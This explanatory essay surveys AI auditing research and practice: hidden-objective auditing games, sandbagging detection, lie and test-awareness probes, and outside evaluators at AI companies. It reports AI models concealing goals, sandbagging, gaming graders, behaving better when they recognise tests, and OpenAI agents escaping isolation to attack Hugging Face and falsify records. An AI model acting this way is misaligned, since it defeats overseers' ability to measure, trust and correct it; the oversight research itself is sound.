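Researchers can measure how much access helps by running an auditing game. A red team trains a flaw into a model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what the red team did. The red team can then tell the blue team what it missed, which nobody can do for certain with a commercial model.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in March 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high marks from the system that grades a model during training without doing what people want. Three of the four blue teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth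 team could only query the model through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, and it failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

The winners had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much each helped. Only one team was limited to queries, and a more skilful team might have succeeded. The game also included no models without hidden flaws, so it did not test whether the winners would have reported a flaw where there was none.

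### Finding the flaw in the training data

Auditors without access to the weights can sometimes find a planted behaviour by examining the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained several versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user seemed to hold extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The main models did this in about 70% of the conversations where the user seemed to hold such views.

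Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through queries, including asking about it directly and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. In 3,150 attempts across seven models, the auditor never found the loyalty when it knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when it knew which views triggered the behaviour but not which politician it favoured. When the auditor knew the politician's name, which a real auditor rarely would, direct questioning worked in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models and in at most 3% on models whose training data contained more harmless conversations.

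Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. This picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although the ratings became less precise. At that level, a sample of 100 has only about a 4% chance of containing no harmful conversations.

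Problems can be much harder to find in real training sets. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a training set had 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss all 250. The auditor would have to screen the entire set and would need some assurance that the developer had handed over all of it. Even a full screen would fail if a bad habit developed from examples that each looked harmless.

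Lamerton and Roger did not test whether the weights or activations would have revealed the loyalty, but their results suggest that much of the winning teams' advantage in the 2025 game could have come from the training data.

### When queries did better

In AuditBench, the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, query-based tools performed best. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

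An AI agent audited each model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were query tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One tool wrote the beginning of the audited model's answers, another had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and the third had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

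The third tool was particularly good at finding a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that used activations helped.

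Tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which changed the model's activations to steer it towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them.

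The agent also made poor use of real evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, highlighted features related to competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. The same tool helped in another case by highlighting features about regulation and government. With it, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but two query tools found it in 15.

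AuditBench does not show that auditors can do without internal access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or a human expert might get more out of the same activations. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious in ordinary answers. Sheshadri and colleagues class the best tools as black-box, but an ordinary chat window does not let users write the start of the model's answer or turn off the chat format, so auditors would need the developer to allow this.

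Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find with white-box tools. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent that used the differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. To make this comparison, an auditor also needs access to the earlier version of the model, and a fault that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a clear trace.

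### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing whether it can do dangerous things. If a model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, developers could release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that tested whether auditors could catch such models. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

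The red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret signal, which the red team could use to prove that the ability was still there. One of the two, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, when it received its password. Without the password it answered 8, which looked like a genuine mistake, as did the small model's answer of 6.

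The blue team had the weights throughout, but for the first 160 person-hours the rules barred it from training the models or using gradients. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. For another 80 hours after that, it could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's suspicion before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
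| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It even said Cedar was the only model it would release. In the second phase, it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its correct answer on Oak, so it finished with two correct answers out of five. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably exaggerate how sure the team was.

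The activations did contain a useful warning about Cedar. The blue team had trained probes to distinguish a model pretending to be an honest character from the same model pretending to be a dishonest one. These probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, even though its answers looked innocent, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives also triggered high scores, as the red team had expected when it trained Baobab and Oak to use many of them. The probes did not detect Oak's underperformance.

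Fine-tuning was the most successful method. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and then measured how much its score on the whole test improved. A single example is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. This method exposed Cedar. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on Oak, but it would probably have worked there too, because researchers later found that training Oak on one solved hacking challenge raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

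Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that were not deliberately underperforming. One of them, Baobab, improved by 10 points on a hard science test, and the team continued to suspect it. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing deliberate underperformance than at proving that it occurred. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know a model's full capabilities, but not for one who must decide whether a developer cheated.

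Only one blue team took part, so luck could have made a large difference. The red team had also trained the underperformance into the models directly, as a dishonest developer might. If a model learned to underperform by itself, its written reasoning might reveal this, or it might resist fine-tuning better than these two did. In an easier practice game, the same blue team identified one of two underperforming models by reading the models' answers and wrongly flagged none of the others.

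### Testing the worst case by changing the weights

Auditors can't try every prompt, so an attacker may find a worse answer than any the auditors saw. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing structures under heavier loads than they will normally carry. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models by altering their weights or activations and measuring what the altered models could do.

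Researchers applied eight methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology to a small Llama model. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the score expected from guessing. Specially designed prompts raised these scores to 39% at most. Tampering with the models raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. The eighth scored only 36% after tampering, but the removal method had also left that model barely able to write fluently.

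The forgotten knowledge could return within 16 steps of fine-tuning, but an auditor who could only send prompts might have concluded that the developer had removed it. Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of how well the models would resist prompts the testers had not tried. Fine-tuning attacks generally did at least as well as the best prompts, and models that resisted one kind of attack tended to resist the other.

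A developer could fairly object that the test is unrealistic for ordinary misuse, because customers cannot change the weights. The objection is weaker if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, plans to publish the weights or might have them stolen. Auditors could also run such tests through an interface, without a copy of the weights.

### How much is access worth in data?

The games vary auditors' access but keep their other resources roughly the same. In practice, an auditor who can't see the activations might ask for more data instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho studied this trade-off by varying three resources together. Cen had earlier co-written the paper that called black-box access the minimum for an audit.

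The first resource was access. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added its logits or probabilities, then its hidden layers (the activations at each depth of the model) one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The second resource was data, measured by the number of queries or conversations available. The third was computing power, measured by the size of the probe that did the auditing. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained a probe for every combination of these resources and repeated this 64 times with different random choices.

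The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average scores for two groups. If a lending model gives men an average approval score of 0.62 and women 0.54, the gap is 0.08. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and used the probes to estimate them from between 4 and 100 queries.

Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose scores vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.3. An auditor who compares the averages of two people per group has a standard error of 0.3 × √(1/2 + 1/2) = 0.3, which is far too large to measure a gap of 0.08. With 50 people per group,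 the standard error falls to 0.3 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.06. The auditor would not learn much about everyone else by seeing the activations for the same 100 people.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about. For example, a lender whose model rejected an applicant could report the model's approval of a similar applicant instead. The researchers used 1,500 small models and chose the substitute inputs so that the false answers looked plausible.

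A probe given only the answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data it had, because an approval looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. On average, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because early layers retain more information about the model's input, so the auditor can see that the activations do not fit the question. More data helped once the probe was given more than the answer, but gains were small beyond about 100 queries per model.

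Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.69, so activations made cheating easier to detect, but detection was still far from certain. A developer might also fake the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking an answer. An auditor with a genuine copy of the weights would not need a probe to detect cheating, because it could run the same query on its own copy and compare the answers.

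The third task, detecting lies, used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main experiment, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

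| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 misranks one pair in ten, and a probe with 0.98 misranks one in 50.

Goyal and colleagues use the term "exchange rate" for how much of one resource makes up for less of another. Here, a probe given one hidden layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one given 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. A developer that wanted to keep its activations private could therefore offer 3,000 conversations instead, and an auditor that needed a score of only 0.90 could accept. An auditor that needed 0.98 would have to refuse, because that score required both the activations and the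 larger number of conversations.

How well extra queries can replace internal access depends on how much data the auditor already has and what the audit is testing. Adding the hidden layer raised the score by about 0.19 with 100 conversations, but by only 0.08 with 3,000. For manipulated answers, data could not replace access, since more answers alone never helped. For fairness, the auditor would do better to ask for more queries than for internal access.

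Access to one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit in the lie experiment. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and a probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035. But results varied across the four models. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where it also kept rising as the probe saw more layers. A rule that gave auditors exactly one layer would therefore suit some models better than others.

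### Lies the probe had not seen

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the access and data available, their average score was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on the others. In one new kind, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely claimed not to know the answer. In another, a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. The score on this last kind fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, which is no better than guessing.

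More data often made this worse. For probes that used hidden layers, it lowered the score on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise when a model was following an instruction to deceive, and more examples made them better at this. Some of the new settings had no such instruction. The sandbagging game had a similar problem, because its probes also learned from models that were pretending to be dishonest.

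Even a probe that scores well would leave an auditor with a lot of work. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies and 100 are lies. A probe that catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies would flag 90 lies and about 5,000 honest replies. The auditor would have to tell them apart by other means, perhaps by checking the facts or asking the question again in different words.

The advantage of reading activations over reading the text may also be smaller than the table suggests. Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Parrack and colleagues in which deception probes with access to activations did only slightly better than detectors without it. Goyal and colleagues also report that existing detectors tend to fail on some kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, especially when the conversation alone does not reveal the lie. An auditor would most want help from activations in those cases.

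Goyal and colleagues' study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used one collection of conversations. The researchers read the trade-offs from contour plots that show the best of 64 runs for each combination, judged on the test data. A real auditor could not pick the best run this way, because it would not know the right answers. However, a better-designed probe might have achieved more with the same resources.

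The study also left out much of what white-box and outside-the-box access provide. Its auditors could not change the weights, read the training data, base each question on the previous answer, or look at company records. It measured compute only as the size of a small probe, so the results do not show whether an auditor could make up for missing access by running thousands of AI agents. The exact figures should not go into a regulation. It is more useful to decide what the audit must establish before negotiating over access.

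### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model writes in its answer or reasoning that it is probably being tested. Anyone who can read the text can count these remarks, but detecting recognition that the model does not mention requires access to the activations.

The problem became widely known in autumn 2025 through Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, as Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had recognised all three test scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative, according to a passage Willison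 (2025) quoted from the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model).

To look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test, researchers usually collect activations from test questions and from ordinary conversations and compare the averages. In a toy model with two activations, the average might be (1, 3) for tests and (3, 2) for ordinary use. The difference, (2, −1), is a direction pointing from tests towards ordinary use. To score a new prompt, the researcher multiplies its two activations by 2 and −1 and adds the results. The average test scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, and the average ordinary conversation scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. A prompt with activations of (2.5, 2) scores 3, so it looks more like ordinary use. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

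*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested probes on 35 open models. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on a model with only about one billion weights, so even small models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. The signal was usually strongest a little before the middle of the model. In Goyal and colleagues' lie experiment, by contrast, the layer nearest the output provided most of the benefit. An auditor with access to only that layer would be well placed to look for lies but would lack the best layer for detecting test awareness.

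Such a probe can be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew its test examples partly from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Benchmark questions tend to be shorter and neater than ordinary conversations, so a probe might respond to the style of a prompt even if nothing in the model corresponds to the idea of being in a test.

Researchers can check this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answers. If steering a model towards "ordinary use" during a safety test makes its behaviour worse, the original result was probably too good. Queries can't test this directly, because rewriting a prompt to look less like a test also changes other things about it. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that it took strong steering across several layers to change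 behaviour, and steering that strong may disturb more than the model's recognition of tests.

### What recent system cards report

Anthropic first used tools of this general kind in the evaluations for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, and later cards have given more detailed figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, breaks down individual conversation turns. In 6.5% of them, the activations suggested that the model recognised a test, but its output did not mention it. In 0.8%, the model mentioned a test without a matching internal signal. Another 9.4% were unclear. If these figures are right, an auditor who only read the output would have missed most of the turns in which the model recognised a test. However, nobody can check the figures against a true answer, and some of the 6.5% may be false alarms.

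Models released in June 2026 showed a similar pattern. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model did not always mention its awareness of tests. The internal analysis also found that when the model took reckless or destructive steps to complete a user's task, its activations indicated that it recognised these steps as wrong while taking them. Someone who saw only the model's actions could not easily have distinguished this from carelessness.

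For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic tried to measure whether recognizing a test had influenced the model's behavior. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

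cheema's complaint is that the card does not say how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might take a risk because it assumes the consequences are not real. The first would make the model look safer than it is and the second more dangerous. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% whether they should trust the test results less, or by how much.

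A simple black-box experiment gave a clearer answer in one case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. But the experiment measured a change in behaviour, which the published internal score did not, and it required only the ability to send prompts.

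The experiment measures only the effect of telling the model about the test. Fable 5.2 might still have suspected a test in the runs without that line. If it did, its rate of cheating in ordinary use could be higher than 34%. An auditor with access to the activations could look for signs of suspicion in those runs and compare cheating rates between runs that show them and runs that don't.

Outside auditors of OpenAI's models have had the same problem. Transformer, an online AI publication, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often in its reasoning than its predecessor did, although it wrote down less of its reasoning overall. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, said that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack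 of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Developers with full access have not solved the problem either. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. But Anthropic can repeat a test while altering the model's activations, or compare the results with activations from real conversations. An auditor with only a chat window has to rely on the company to run these checks and publish what it finds.

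## What do auditors working inside AI companies see and miss?

Outside evaluators usually get to test a new AI model only shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues noted that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run tests the team has already built, but it leaves little time to follow up anything strange. If an AI agent does something alarming in one run out of 200, the team needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and then has to work out why it happened.

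Testing before release remained common in 2026. The nonprofit METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But companies can refuse such testing, and Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

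METR has argued since January 2025 that pre-release testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. The developer's own staff may use it for weeks or months before then, and an outsider can't examine that use without some access to the company.

### Records, staff and internal systems

Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. When METR reviewed one of these in October 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This is closer to the FDA's approach than to Nevada's, because the reviewer starts from the company's own argument and asks to see the evidence for it.

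The argument does not always hold up. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A reviewer could make all of these objections without access to the model's weights or activations, but would need to know how Anthropic ran the survey.

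Some flaws are visible only to people who can use the company's internal systems. For example, AI companies monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour with software that customers never interact with. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

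METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot, and all four companies took part voluntarily.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

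OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI |
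| Questions | Seven, including what happened when, how the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents during training, a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |
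| Payment | None, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits |

The agents' raw reasoning was the most valuable part. It indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. It also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Records of what the agents did to Hugging Face's servers would probably not have settled either point.

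The investigators planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. In their first report to the company, they asked how it had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and invited them back again. On that third visit, they discovered that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages. It was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that handed out much of the work, but they had thought it was a phase of one of the agents' projects. If they had left after two days, they would have had poorer data and kept at least one mistaken idea about who was organising the other agents.

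Even six days was very short. If all three investigators worked ten hours a day, they had about eight minutes on site for each extremely long transcript. So they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

The restrictions on scope were more serious than the shortage of time. The report describes what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI missed earlier warnings or whether its planned fixes were any good. Some of the FDA's most damaging findings about St. Jude Medical concerned how the company handled earlier warnings. The METR and Redwood team could not have made a similar finding without going beyond its agreed questions. The team also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication,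 and did not check the claims in it.

### The investigators' defence, and their critics

OpenAI limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

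That assurance does not cover the changes the investigators made to the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. A removed number leaves a visible gap, but readers can't tell whether an earlier draft put an awkward finding first. Some of the changes may well have improved the report.

In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and argue that the exercise set a strong precedent, because OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked.

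This is a reasonable defence of accepting the invitation, because the team had no power to enter OpenAI without one, and if it had refused, the public would have had little besides OpenAI's own account. The same argument is a weaker defence of letting the prospect of future invitations affect the wording. The footnote is candid, but readers can't tell from it which sentences would have been harsher.

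Curi (2026) reported a different complaint in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from those companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is probably true and helps explain the conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove them.

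Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency should not depend on the companies' goodwill. His point applies even to evaluators with no ties to anyone, because OpenAI chose the dates and a more independent team would also have had to accept them or not take part.

### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators work inside a company continuously instead of visiting after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company kept to its safety practices, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

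On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

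Accenture therefore relies on Anthropic, its paying client, as a supplier. Nevada also lets manufacturers pay test laboratories, but bars the laboratories from having any other stake in the manufacturers. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that it was paying only because neither source existed yet. The Gujarat experiment with centrally paid pollution inspectors gives this view some support.

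Nobody had settled what embedded evaluators may see or what they must report. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies. The term "employee-like access" is vague, because a new engineer and the head of safety are both employees but presumably can't open the same files.

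Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR. It had also signed a White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators. The METR team had six members, who were given company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

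Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR meets this standard better than Accenture. It runs on donations, and it promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't avoid, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it could probably manage without a company's favour, but it would find it much harder to manage without the company's data.

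### Who decides what the public can read?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

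The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees observe the evaluators, and another was to bar evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both would offer some protection, but an employee may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who knows only one company can't tell whether its safeguards are unusually weak.

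Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

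A company that must approve a report before publication has much more power than one that can only redact it. It can prevent publication by withholding approval, and the public may never learn that the report exists. If the company can only redact, readers at least find out that something is missing, provided the evaluator is free to tell them.

METR has better terms at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, though EconoTimes noted that it could still require some redactions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published a study showing how much a company can remove without a veto.

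METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

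METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. These claims matter to anyone deciding how urgently to regulate AI, but the public can't see most of the evidence that METR considered strongest.

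A committee of British MPs tried to see the redacted material, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about it on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the unredacted report and the missing information were too commercially sensitive to provide. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Nevada's gambling regulator, by comparison, can inspect whatever a manufacturer gave its test laboratory.

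Anthropic's worry about its competitors is legitimate. A graph of how much computing power the company spends on different kinds of research could help a rival and also be the best evidence of how fast its research is moving. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it all together. Redaction does the most harm in such cases, because another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. A second group of evaluators could read the full report in confidence, and competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked it.

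### Depth against independence

An auditor's independence matters more as access gets deeper. Anyone with an account and some money can check published results by running the same queries, but the public has to trust the people who review confidential documents because hardly anyone else can repeat their work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. The comparison with bank supervisors also fails, because a bank can't ask its regulator to leave.

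METR's record is better than this suggests. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and disagreed with the company again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and a lot of other unpublished data for the review. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to use that access to publish such a doubt.

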